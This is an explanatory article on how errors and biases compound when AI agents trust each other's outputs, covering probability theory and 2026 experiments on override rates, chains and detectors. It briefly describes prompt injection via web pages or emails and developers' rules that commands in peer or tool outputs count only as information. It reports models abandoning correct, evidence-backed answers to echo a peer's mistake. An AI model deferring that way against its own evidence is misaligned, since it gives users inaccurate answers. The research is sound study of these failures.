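# How Errors and Biases Compound in Networks of Agents That Trust Each Other's Outputs

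## What it means for agents to treat each other's outputs as evidence

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, that takes in messages and produces outputs for others to use. People can be agents too, and most of the theory was first developed for them. A network of agents is a group in which one agent's output becomes another's input. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, gives each part to a subagent and combines the results. Other networks run in a line. For example, one agent searches a set of documents, a second summarises what the search found, and a third drafts a recommendation from the summary without opening the documents. Anything that one agent produces and another receives is a peer output, and each step in which a claim passes from one agent to the next is a hop.

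In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents had been working at any one time in August on its most-used internal research and engineering platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This figure does not show how many of them read one another's work. Networks also cross company borders. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which agents deal with counterparties outside the organisation. In the second kind, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

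An agent that rechecked everything it received would repeat its peers' work, so dividing the labour would save nothing. Agents in a network therefore have to trust each other to some extent, and the difficulty is deciding how much and in what form.

### Evidence and instructions

A message from a peer can change what an agent believes ("the table holds 4,000 records") or what it sets out to do ("delete the duplicates"). Developers have worried a good deal about the second effect, and have published strict rules about it, because an attacker can hide commands in a web page or an email and hope that a model obeys them.

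Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, reserves the right to give instructions for "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. When a Claude orchestrator directs Claude subagents, it acts as their operator or user, so the messages it sends them are instructions. The subagents' outputs are conversational inputs to the orchestrator, like search results or documents a user has shared. If an output contains a command, the orchestrator should treat the command's presence as information rather than as an instruction to follow.

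OpenAI's rules are similar. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a "chain of command" in which instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users, and the higher authority prevails when instructions conflict. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes a version of the Spec that ranks tools below all three and by default treats their outputs as untrusted data, so any instructions in those outputs count only as information. A subagent that a developer connects as a tool would fall under that rule. Both companies present these documents as aims and concede that their models do not always live up to them.

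An agent that follows these rules perfectly can refuse every command in a peer's message and still believe every claim in it. Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement about what to believe. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of an unreliable website. A subagent running the same model as its orchestrator presumably belongs somewhere between the two. The constitution gives no scale for placing it, but probability theory does.

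### What one report adds to a belief

Here, an agent's belief in a true-or-false claim means the probability p that the agent assigns to the claim being true. The claim's log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), using natural logarithms throughout. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, 70% gives log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and 99% gives about 4.6. Negative log-odds mean that the claim is more likely false than true.

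Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, becomes an addition on this scale:

log-odds after the report = log-odds before it + log [ P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false) ]

The last term is the weight of the report. If a report is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, its ratio is 1 and its weight is 0.

Most of the calculations below use the same example. A yes-or-no claim starts at even odds, and several agents each have private evidence about it, meaning whatever an agent knows before it reads any peer output. That evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is right. An agent whose evidence points to "yes" therefore moves from log-odds of 0 to 0.85. If it then reads a "yes" from an equally reliable peer, it adds another 0.85 and reaches 1.69, a probability of about 84%. If the peer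 reports "no", the two weights cancel and the agent returns to even odds.

This addition is exact only if the reports are independent of each other once the truth of the claim is fixed. In general, the weight of a second report depends on how likely it was if the claim is true, relative to how likely it was if the claim is false, given everything the agent has already taken in. If the second peer merely copied the first, its report was certain either way, so the ratio is 1 and the agent's belief should not change. If the two peers looked at separate things and erred independently, the earlier report does not affect the ratio and the full 0.85 applies. An agent that treats a peer's output as ordinary evidence adds the full weight without checking which of these cases holds.

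*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives an example in which six analysts predict that a firm will default. Of the first three, one has read the firm's audited accounts, one has payment data from its banks, and one has interviewed its suppliers. The other three give different, detailed arguments that all derive from a single credit-rating report. A reader who sees only the six predictions has no obvious way to tell that the first three deserve more weight.

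The sum of logarithms is a standard for judging how language models use messages, not a description of how they read them. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that some models come close to simply trusting what they are told. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It depended on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. The listener was not warned that a source might be unreliable. The researchers compared it with a policy that averages every report and with one that drops the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models recovered more of the gap between the trusting policy and the best possible one. As the rate of lying rose, routing accuracy stayed near 0.85 for the model Mythos 5 and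 fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models. The overlapping reports made the task easier by letting the listener notice contradictions, which it could not do in a pipeline where each agent hears from exactly one other.

### Why listen to peers at all

The case for listening to other agents is old and rests on arithmetic. Suppose five agents from the example, each right 70% of the time, vote on the claim using only their private evidence. The majority is right if at least three of them are. The chance that exactly three are right is 30.9%, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. This improvement doesn't require any individual agent to become more accurate.

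The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters err independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then the accuracy of the majority rises with the size of the panel (for odd-numbered panels) and approaches certainty. When each voter is 70% accurate, the majority is right 92% of the time in a panel of eleven and 98% of the time in a panel of twenty-five. When each voter is right less than half the time, larger panels approach certain error.

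The size of the majority also matters. Opposing votes cancel in log-odds, so a unanimous panel of five carries the weight of five reports and warrants a belief of 98.6%, while a four-to-one split carries the net weight of three and warrants 92.7%. A three-to-two split, which happens on about 44% of questions, is no stronger evidence than a single agent's report. An orchestrator that passes on "the panel concluded yes" without the count discards the information needed to tell these cases apart.

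Voting, though, works poorly for some kinds of knowledge. Anthropic also ran what psychologists call a hidden-profile task, in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held showed that the other was right. A lone agent given all the facts at once chose correctly almost every time. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%, well below the 50% expected from chance. A vote without discussion would probably have failed too, since the facts most agents could see favoured the wrong option. To choose correctly, the groups needed one member to insist on a fact that only it held and the others to give way.

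The listener with the lying scout among its sources needed to be more suspicious, while the groups needed to be more willing to believe a lone dissenter. As Anthropic points out, raising or lowering trust across the board fixes one of these failures and worsens the other.

### Bias and noise

Condorcet's condition of independence hides a distinction between two kinds of error. Noise varies at random from one output to the next. Bias leans the same way each time. If several agents estimate the same quantity, with the same bias and with noise that is independent between them, the error of their average follows a simple formula:

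mean squared error = bias² + (variance of the noise) / (number of estimates)

Suppose a repair will cost 1,000 dollars, and the agents' estimates are 100 dollars too low on average, with a standard deviation of 200 dollars. A single estimate is typically off by about 224 dollars, and the average of twenty-five estimates by about 108. Adding more agents will not bring the typical error below 100 dollars, but the average will look very precise because it will hardly change.

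The same holds for a yes-or-no claim. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If all five are wrong on the same 30% of questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent alone.

Agents built on the same model tend strongly to behave alike. In an early trial, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This was not an error, since a branch has no correct name, but 30 independent choices would be very unlikely to match so often. In a swarm of agents that had to build something impressive, over half chose one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic expects agents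 outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude, but still to act much more alike than people would in the same situation.

### What can go wrong between agents

Suppose a search agent misreads a supplier's contract and reports that the price is fixed for three years, when it is fixed for two. A second agent copies the figure into a summary. The error has passed through one hop without growing or shrinking.

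An error can also grow. The next agent, which prepares a budget, reads "fixed for three years", calls this a long-term price guarantee, and uses the same price for all five years of its forecast. Each step looks reasonable to someone who sees only the message before it.

A claim can also stay the same while confidence in it rises. Three more agents read the summary and mention the fixed price in their reports, so the orchestrator finds four messages in agreement about a contract that only one agent has opened. If it counts each message as separate evidence, with the log-odds of 0.85 from the running example, it reaches 3.39, or a belief of about 97%, when the evidence supports 70%. This is usually called double counting. It can happen with true claims as easily as with false ones, and a test that scores only final answers will miss it when the claim is true.

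None of this is inevitable. Had the budget agent held a copy of the contract, the same hop could have corrected the figure.

### Where the ideas come from

The Marquis de Condorcet published his theorem in 1785, with juries and assemblies in mind, for voters who do not talk to each other. In 1974 the American statistician Morris DeGroot described a group in which each member repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, and asked when the group comes to agree. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the first herding models, in which people who decide one after another can sensibly ignore their private information and copy those who decided before them.

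Engineers met the problem in sensor networks, where a sensor's estimate can return to it as part of another sensor's estimate. Bara traces this line of work through Julier and Uhlmann, who in 1997 gave a method for combining estimates whose correlation is unknown, and through McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy, who in 2003 studied the overconfidence that results when a sensor treats its own returning data as new. In 2004, Dietrich and List revisited Condorcet's jury model and assumed that all jurors share the same body of evidence. Adding jurors no longer made a correct verdict nearly certain, because the evidence itself could mislead even the most competent jurors.

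Much of this older work assumed a fixed set of sources, such as a given number of jurors or sensors. A system of language-model agents creates its own sources. An orchestrator can send one document to ten agents, have an eleventh translate the results, and have a twelfth criticise them, all at very little cost. In Bara's account, it may then mistake the dependence it has created for corroboration.

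## Measuring what one agent does with one peer's message

Whether errors grow or shrink in a network depends on what each agent does with the messages it receives. To measure the effect of a message, a researcher has to find out what the same agent would have answered without it. Observing the network is not enough, because an agent whose final answer matches its peer's may have copied that answer or reached it independently, and a wrong answer may come from the message or from the agent's own mistake.

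### The hidden, shown and reversed test

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, made this comparison for a single hop. One agent, the sender, drafts an answer and gives its reasoning. A second agent, the receiver, gets the draft, the question and enough evidence to answer the question itself, such as the relevant passages or the structure of a database. The researchers hold the question and the evidence fixed and vary only the message. They hide it behind a neutral placeholder, show it as written, or show a version in which another model has reversed the conclusion, so that a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one right. The value of the message is then:

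value = accuracy with the message shown − accuracy with the message hidden

A value near zero can mean that the message changed nothing, or that it corrected some answers and made as many others wrong. Two more rates distinguish these cases. The override rate is the share of the correct answers a receiver gives alone that become wrong after it reads the message. The rescue rate is the share of its wrong answers that become correct. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) splits answer changes in the same way, because a change can raise accuracy only if the first answer was wrong.

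The reversed message tests whether the receiver is following the conclusion or merely reacting to having something extra to read. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the average scores were as follows, in percent:

| Sender's original answer | Message hidden | Message shown | Conclusion reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (100 questions) | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
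| Wrong (100 questions) | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |

A receiver that scored 90.8 alone scored 57.0 when it had the same passages and a message supporting a wrong answer. Reversing the message also changed some of the sender's reasoning, so the researchers tried a stricter version that altered only the final answer line and at most one other sentence. With this edit, one receiver lost 9 of 81 correct answers on HotpotQA, and three receivers lost a single answer out of 113 on a set of database tasks.

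### Correct answers lost and wrong answers repaired

The full experiment tested each of five receivers on the same five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. One benchmark, BIRD, asks for database queries, and the other four ask about passages of text. Counting each receiver separately, the receivers answered 2,667 questions correctly in at least two of three attempts without a message. After reading the sender's message, they got 297 of those questions wrong, an override rate of 11.1%.

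The rate differed greatly between pairings. On the BIRD benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 alone answered 75 of 150 questions correctly. After reading the peer's messages, it got 24 of those 75 wrong (32%) and corrected only 6 of the others, so its accuracy fell from 50% to 38%. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini on the 2WikiMultihopQA benchmark lost 1 of 67 correct answers and corrected 29 of 53 wrong ones. Much of the contrast comes from the sender, which was wrong on 61% of the BIRD questions and 13% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions. Across the whole experiment, help and harm nearly cancelled. For receivers with their own evidence, a message changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

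When a message did harm, it was usually by supplying the wrong answer. Gong and colleagues checked 82 overrides, most of them on HotpotQA, and in 77 the receiver had adopted the sender's specific mistake. A receiver that was only confused would have made more varied errors.

They also tested whether the receiver lost correct answers simply because it looked at the questions again. GPT-4o-mini lost 17 correct answers on the BIRD questions when it saw the message, but only 2 when it took the same number of passes without one. Deference to a teammate did not appear to explain the losses either. On 64 HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer alone and the sender had got wrong, it gave way on 17 when the prompt attributed the draft to a teammate, 16 when it attributed the draft to an unverified tool, and 18 when it named no source. With an explicit instruction that the evidence took precedence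 over the draft, it still gave way on 16. Having the receiver commit to an answer before it saw the message did not help either. Tests this small could miss a modest effect, but none of these measures removed the problem.

The receivers' written reasoning shows that they had often read the evidence. One question asked when the football club Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, and the passages listed a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the 2010 date when it worked alone. After a message proposing the 2005 date, it quoted only the league win and agreed. In another case it wrote that its teammate "oddly picks" an answer, then chose the same answer "for consistency". Written reasoning is an unreliable record of how a model reaches its answer, so these excerpts show only that the receiver had the evidence and still answered against it.

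GPT-4o-mini, the sender and main receiver in these experiments, is a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Three of the four newer receivers had higher override rates on BIRD, so its age does not explain the overrides. None of the five receivers was among the strongest models available in September 2026, when the researchers ran the tests, and the rates may differ for stronger models.

### Why a message the receiver could ignore can still do harm

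If reading a message uses no resources, the message cannot lower an ideal receiver's average accuracy. The receiver can always ignore the message and give the answer it would have given without it, so its best policy must be at least as accurate as having no message. This result comes from value-of-information theory, which studies how much a piece of evidence is worth to a decision-maker.

The guarantee applies to average accuracy, so the agent can still do worse on individual questions. The agent in the running example is right 70% of the time, and the majority verdict of five other such agents is right about 84% of the time. If the agent can't tell hard questions from easy ones, it does best to adopt the verdict every time. It then gets wrong about 16% of the questions it would have answered correctly alone, but its overall accuracy rises from 70% to 84%. An override rate above zero therefore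 doesn't prove that the receiver is at fault.

A negative message value is better evidence of one, because it means the receiver would have done better to ignore its peer. Excluding DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Gong and colleagues found a value significantly below zero in 13 of 20 pairings, 6 of which remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Some of this loss may have occurred because the receivers didn't know how reliable the sender was, which the theory assumes they do. They were told only that the draft might be mistaken, not that the sender got most of the BIRD questions wrong.

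Ignorance of the sender does not explain everything, though. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the probabilities that models gave to possible answers before and after receiving a suggestion. Under Bayes' rule, a receiver should carry over its earlier log-odds in full, however much it trusts the source. All nine models tested on arithmetic carried over only a fraction of theirs, between 0.20 and 0.65.

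A receiver that is 90% confident in an answer has log-odds of 2.20. A contrary report from a peer that is right 70% of the time should subtract 0.85, leaving the receiver 79% confident. If the receiver discounts its earlier log-odds to 40% of their value, it starts from 0.88 instead and ends at almost even odds. It gives the peer's report the correct weight in both cases, so the error comes entirely from discounting its own earlier belief.

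### How many rescues pay for the overrides

Let a be the receiver's accuracy without the message. Then:

value = (1 − a) × rescue rate − a × override rate

The message raises accuracy only if the rescue rate exceeds the override rate multiplied by the receiver's odds of being right alone, a/(1 − a), where a is its accuracy without the message. With an override rate of 11%, a receiver that is right 80% of the time alone has odds of 4 to 1, so the rescue rate must exceed 44%. At 95% accuracy the odds are 19 to 1, and the rescue rate would have to exceed 209%, which is impossible. At this override rate, the message cannot raise accuracy once the receiver is right more than about 90% of the time alone.

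The 11% override rate depends on the sender as well as the receiver, so a designer can't assume it holds in another network. About 90% of the overrides that Gong and colleagues could classify happened when the sender was wrong. The override rate is therefore roughly how often the sender is wrong on questions the receiver can answer alone, multiplied by the chance that the receiver gives way to a wrong message. GPT-4o-mini gave way on 17 of the 64 questions, or 27%, that it could answer alone but received a wrong message about. At that rate, a sender that is wrong on 40% of the questions the receiver can answer alone produces an override rate of about 11%, and one that is wrong on 10% produces 2.7%. With the better sender, the receiver with 95% accuracy gains from the exchange if the message corrects more than about 51% of its errors.

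When Gong and colleagues replaced the original sender with GPT-5.4, the value of a message to GPT-4o-mini rose on two sets of multi-passage questions. On HotpotQA it went from −5.7 points to +2.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and on the other set it went from +7.7 to +29.3. The better sender put fewer of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers at risk, but its remaining errors could still displace them.

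Kawada and Kellis put the trade-off in terms of how reliable the sender has to be:

required reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong message) / (accuracy after a right message − accuracy after a wrong message)

Suppose a receiver gives up 30% of its correct answers when the message is wrong, and accepts a right message on 80% of the questions it would have missed. If it is right 80% of the time alone, its accuracy is 96% after right messages and 56% after wrong ones, and the sender has to be right more than 60% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time alone and has the same habits, the sender has to be right about 88% of the time. (Both figures assume that the sender is equally reliable on the questions the receiver finds easy and those it finds hard.)

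In the arithmetic experiments, the reliability required of the sender did rise with the receiver's competence. When a model was right only about a tenth of the time, even a wrong suggestion usually helped if it was close to the truth. Five of the nine models also had a range of competence in which even right suggestions lowered accuracy, so no sender could have been reliable enough.

A single score for the receiver is not enough to predict whether a peer's messages will raise or lower its accuracy. *Wavering Oracles* (2026), which examines how a model responds to feedback, defines selectivity as the rate at which the model accepts correct suggestions minus the rate at which wrong suggestions make it abandon correct answers. The receiver with 80% accuracy in the last example has a selectivity of 50 points, whichever sender it is paired with. It gains 4 points of accuracy when the sender is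 right 70% of the time but loses 4 when the sender is right half the time. Anyone choosing whether to connect two agents needs both rates, as well as the receiver's accuracy when working alone and the sender's reliability.

Making the receiver more resistant to its peers does not avoid the trade-off either. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compares six methods of making models less conformist and finds that instructions to resist peers make an agent less receptive to them whether they are right or wrong. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models asked to reflect before revising mostly returned to their first answers. This reversed both harmful and helpful changes, though harmful ones somewhat more often.

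The frontier study found one exception. When an agent can reach the answer by a procedure it can finish, such as arithmetic or running code, having it do so before it sees its peers' answers protects correct answers without the usual drawback. Answering first failed in Gong and colleagues' experiment, but probably because no such procedure settles a question about several passages, so the receiver's first answer is one more reading of the text and has no special authority when a peer disagrees.

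### Removing messages that look wrong

Gong and colleagues measured how much detecting and withholding wrong messages could improve accuracy, with GPT-4o-mini as the receiver. Removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points on BIRD and 1.7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, while removing a correct one lowered it by 20.7 and 25.4 points.

A detector's precision is the share of the messages it flags that really are wrong. Withholding the flagged messages pays only if:

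precision > loss from removing a right message / (gain from removing a wrong one + loss from removing a right one)

This gives a break-even precision of about 66% on BIRD and 94% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The researchers then tried a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw the message and the evidence and judged whether the conclusion was likely to be wrong. On BIRD its precision was 92%, and withholding the messages it flagged raised accuracy from 40% to 46%. On 2WikiMultihopQA most messages were right, so most of those it flagged were false alarms. Its precision was 35%, and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.0%. The same detector can thus raise or lower accuracy depending on how reliable the sender is, which matters when deciding where to place checks in a network.

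A message with a wrong conclusion may still contain useful work. When Kimi-K2.6 was the sender on one set of multi-passage questions, its wrong messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19.1 points on those it could not. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. Filtering messages only by their final answer would discard that reasoning too.

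### What makes a wrong message persuasive

Receivers defer to some wrong messages more than others. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) placed models in a simulated workplace chat where four sources disagreed about a number, and asked each model for its best estimate. In one version, the number was a company's customer retention rate. An analyst who disagreed with everyone else gave a figure either alone or with a description of the method, and sometimes added statistics.

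Some of those statistics were impossible. The analyst claimed to have studied 2,400 accounts and reported a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, when a sample of that size gives a margin of about 1.7. A figure given without explanation hardly moved the models' estimates, and neither did technical jargon that did not fit the task. A plausible description of the method moved the estimates most of the way towards the analyst's figure. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and the additional shift from impossible statistics was about 74% as large.

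When the six models reviewed the analyst's claim by itself, each identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and in roughly half to three quarters of those cases they still endorsed the analyst.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist naming the exact flaws to look for. They conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, but their figures are a little more encouraging for some models. On a scale where 1 means adopting the analyst's figure outright, the checklist reduced GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by 0.04. Two other models relied more on both. Such a checklist can only name flaws its writer has anticipated.

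Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between checking a claim and using the result of the check. They gave twelve models logic puzzles that are hard to solve but whose proposed solutions are easy to check. When asked only to check a proposal, eleven models rejected at least 90% of the faulty ones. When asked to solve the puzzle after being shown a faulty proposal, all twelve adopted it at least 93% of the time. These were openly available models of modest to medium size, and in related science tasks most of them wrote out almost no reasoning before answering. The exception was Gemma-4-31B, which adopted fewer wrong answers the longer it deliberated. Models that reason at length may therefore do better, but only if they use that reasoning to check the message.

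Claimed authority also matters in their experiments. In all nine models tested, a wrong number was more persuasive when the message said that a calculator had produced it than when it said only that the sender believed it. Any sender can claim to have used a calculator, so this extra trust is open to abuse. The source made no detectable difference in the relabelling test, but the messages in that test included a chain of reasoning. Kawada and Kellis supplied only a number, which leaves a receiver little except the source to go on.

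Their most troubling result for networks is that models more readily accept a wrong answer they are already prone to giving. They sampled each model's unaided answers to an arithmetic problem, found its most common wrong answer, and later presented that answer as a suggestion. Gemma-4-31B adopted this answer 65% of the time, but comparable wrong numbers only 6% of the time. The other models showed the same tendency, though the difference was small for some because they accepted nearly every suggestion.

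A careful receiver would be most suspicious of these answers. Suppose a sender is right 70% of the time and reports 137 for a sum whose true value may be 127. If its errors are spread evenly over a hundred values, it would report 137 by mistake only 0.3% of the time, and the report would raise the log-odds of 137 over 127 by 5.5. If half of its errors on this sum are 137, the increase is only 1.5. Two agents running the same model are likely to share such common mistakes, so a peer's agreement on one of them is weak evidence that the answer is right.

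The override rate misses most of this harm. On at least 77% of the arithmetic problems that Kawada and Kellis could compare, the model already gave its most likely wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one before any message arrived. The receiver would probably have been wrong anyway, so the test does not count a correct answer as lost. But after the message, two agents appear to agree on the error, and the next agent in line receives it with that added support.

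## Calculating how an error grows along a chain

The usual way to estimate how often a chain of agents will be right is to multiply the reliabilities of its steps. If each of three agents does its part correctly 90% of the time, the chain is right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. A chain of ten such agents would be right 35% of the time. Even if each step is 99% reliable, the chain's reliability falls below 50% at 69 steps.

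According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), this rule assumes that the steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct only if every step is. The second assumption makes every error permanent. Under the second assumption, if the search agent misreads the contract, the budget must be wrong, even if the budget agent can read the contract itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the product only as a baseline, because an agent can recover from an error and dependence between steps can push the true figure well above or below it. For example, if three agents are each correct 90% of the time and fail on exactly the same questions, all three are correct together 90% of the time.

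*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the multiplication rule with the results of ten models on tasks of different lengths. One model, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the rule predicts 33%, but the model solved 22%. The paper links such shortfalls to agents that persist in an error once they have made it. But persistence only makes the rule exact and can't make success fall faster than the rule predicts. A faster fall requires later steps to fail more often even when the earlier ones went well, perhaps because long tasks are harder in other ways. Across all ten models, average success fell more slowly than the rule predicts, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

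### What repair changes

Let m be the chance that a correct claim becomes wrong at a hop, and c the repair rate, the chance that a wrong claim becomes right. If e is the share of claims that are wrong before a hop, then:

share wrong after the hop = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × m

The share of wrong claims, e, stops changing when agents repair errors as fast as they make them. This happens at e = m/(m + c), where m is the chance that an agent makes a correct claim wrong and c is the chance that it repairs a wrong one. With m = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the share settles at 25%. A claim that starts out correct has a 10% chance of being wrong after one hop, 16% after two and 23% after five, and the chance never passes 25%. Without repair, the chance would be 41% after five hops and 65% after ten.

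Each hop also shrinks the distance to the final level by the factor 1 − m − c, here 0.6, so the chain soon loses track of where it started. A claim that enters the chain wrong still has a 31% chance of being wrong after five hops, not much more than the 23% for a claim that entered right. It follows that another hop improves matters only if more than m/(m + c) of the arriving claims are wrong. A first agent that errs 5% of the time would do better to deliver its answer directly than to send it down this chain. (The rate m differs from the override rate, which compares the agent's answer with the one it would have given alone.)

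Some errors can't be repaired because an agent has already acted on them, for example by sending a payment or deleting a file. The calculations so far leave this out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds it to the model, with illustrative chances of 3% per step that an error enters and 5% per step that an existing error causes permanent failure. With these figures, a 100-step run has about an 11% chance of avoiding failure if there is no repair, and about a 68% chance with a repair rate of 30%. Failure is still certain in the very long run, but repair can delay it considerably.

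### How much chains of language models repair

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original request and all the earlier drafts before writing its own. The researchers split the drafts into individual claims and tracked them along the chain. The second agent corrected 31.8% of the tracked claims and made 8.9% worse, while the third corrected 38.6% and made 5.6% worse. A few of the tracked claims were right to begin with, so the correction figures are only rough estimates of a repair rate, but they are close to the 30% assumed above.

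The researchers also scored each draft for unsupported content, from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Much of this fall may come from the order of the models. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for the first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches the average for the third, so each model evidently kept the same position throughout the main runs. LLaMA's drafts might have scored lower anywhere in the chain. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. The scores for chains ending with GPT-5.3 are still lower than the 0.418 it averaged when it wrote first, so revision probably helped.

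Accuracy against reference facts nevertheless fell from 0.789 to 0.769, because later agents sometimes distorted or removed true statements while making corrections. The paper mentions chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but reports no results for them. We therefore don't yet know whether the error share levels off as the formula predicts. Two of the three models, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, date from 2024.

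Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain whose agents had far less information for correcting errors. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios from them, a writer described the analysis in 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the text for consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings. In their example, the researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst then calculates an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes it to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the paragraph, which is well reasoned but relies on the wrong figure.

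They planted 346 false figures in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, shifting most by 15% to 40%. With no checks in the chain, 92% of the false figures were still present in the analyst's output, 66% in the writer's and 61% in the reviewer's. Most of the loss occurred at the writer's step, because the writer had to condense. Leaving out a false figure doesn't correct the error, since conclusions drawn from it can remain.

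In another run, Singh and Pawar put a program at each handoff to compare every figure with reference values. They report that these checks missed 24.6% of planted errors between researcher and analyst, 48.3% between analyst and writer, and 89.3% between writer and reviewer. They call this share the escape probability, and conclude that nearly nine in ten errors are unrecoverable once they become part of a narrative.

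Errors do get harder to catch once a writer has worked them into prose, but by much less than the third check's 89.3% miss rate suggests. All three percentages are shares of the original 346 errors, and only 24.6% of the planted figures remained in the text when the third check ran. It flagged 10.7% of the original number, which is about 43% of those it could still have found. Calculated the same way, the first check caught 78% and the second 74%.

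Singh and Pawar also multiply the three escape probabilities, which predicts that 10.6% of the errors will survive, but 16.2% did. They attribute the gap to reformatted and rounded numbers, which would also explain why the checks tended to miss the same errors. The first check caught 75.4% by itself, and all three together caught 76.9%. A single check at the end left 58.4% of the errors in place because there was no later agent to act on what it found. The chains ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small models from 2024 and 2025.

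The two experiments differ in what the later agents knew. A model that learned about photosynthesis in training has private evidence it can use to correct a draft about it, but a reviewer without access to Boeing's accounts has no such evidence. Even a more capable reviewer could only judge whether the number looks plausible.

### A lean that every agent shares

The repair formula assumes that an error either occurs or doesn't, but a bias can build up in amounts too small for anyone to call an error. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, no agent has any evidence about it, and each agent adds 0.2 to the log-odds it receives. Belief in the claim is 55% after one hop, 73% after five and 88% after ten. Two independent reports from the 70% agents of the running example would justify only 84%. If the sign of the 0.2 were random at each hop, it would be noise, and belief after ten hops would typically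 lie between 35% and 65%.

When every agent adds its own evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and passes on its full log-odds, belief moves towards the truth by an average of 0.34 per hop. A lean of 0.2 in the wrong direction slows this to 0.14. If the lean is more than 0.34, belief moves towards the wrong answer on average, and adding agents makes the result worse.

The gain per hop is the size of a bias after a hop divided by its size before. Above 1 the bias grows, and below 1 it shrinks. In the example without evidence, the gain is 2 at the second hop, 1.5 at the third and 1.11 at the tenth, although every agent behaves in the same way. To see where a bias is heading, it helps to separate what an agent does with the bias it inherits from what it adds:

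bias after the hop = r × bias before the hop + a

If r is 1, as in the example, the bias grows by the same amount at every hop, without limit. If r is below 1, the bias levels off at a/(1 − r). With a = 0.2, it levels off at 0.4 (a belief of 60%) when r = 0.5, and at 1.0 (73%) when r = 0.8. If r is above 1, the growth accelerates, and with r = 1.2 ten hops produce a belief of over 99%. An agent might have an r above 1 if it turned "probably" into "almost certainly", or if it counted its predecessor's conclusion and the reasons for it as separate evidence.

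A bias that will eventually level off can still have a gain above 1 at every hop while it grows. A short experiment that finds growth therefore doesn't show that the bias will keep growing all the way to the limit. Determining that requires checking whether the gain is falling towards 1.

### Preferences that harden without new evidence

Li, Gao and Wang (2026) measured how bias grows along a chain of agents in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*. They adapted 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, an Anthropic benchmark for discrimination in language models' decisions. In each scenario, three people of different age, gender and race compete for something, such as a kidney or a visa. Each agent assigned the three people probabilities that summed to 1 and gave its reasons. In the simplest set-up, four copies of one model answered in turn, and each read the reasons of all those before it.

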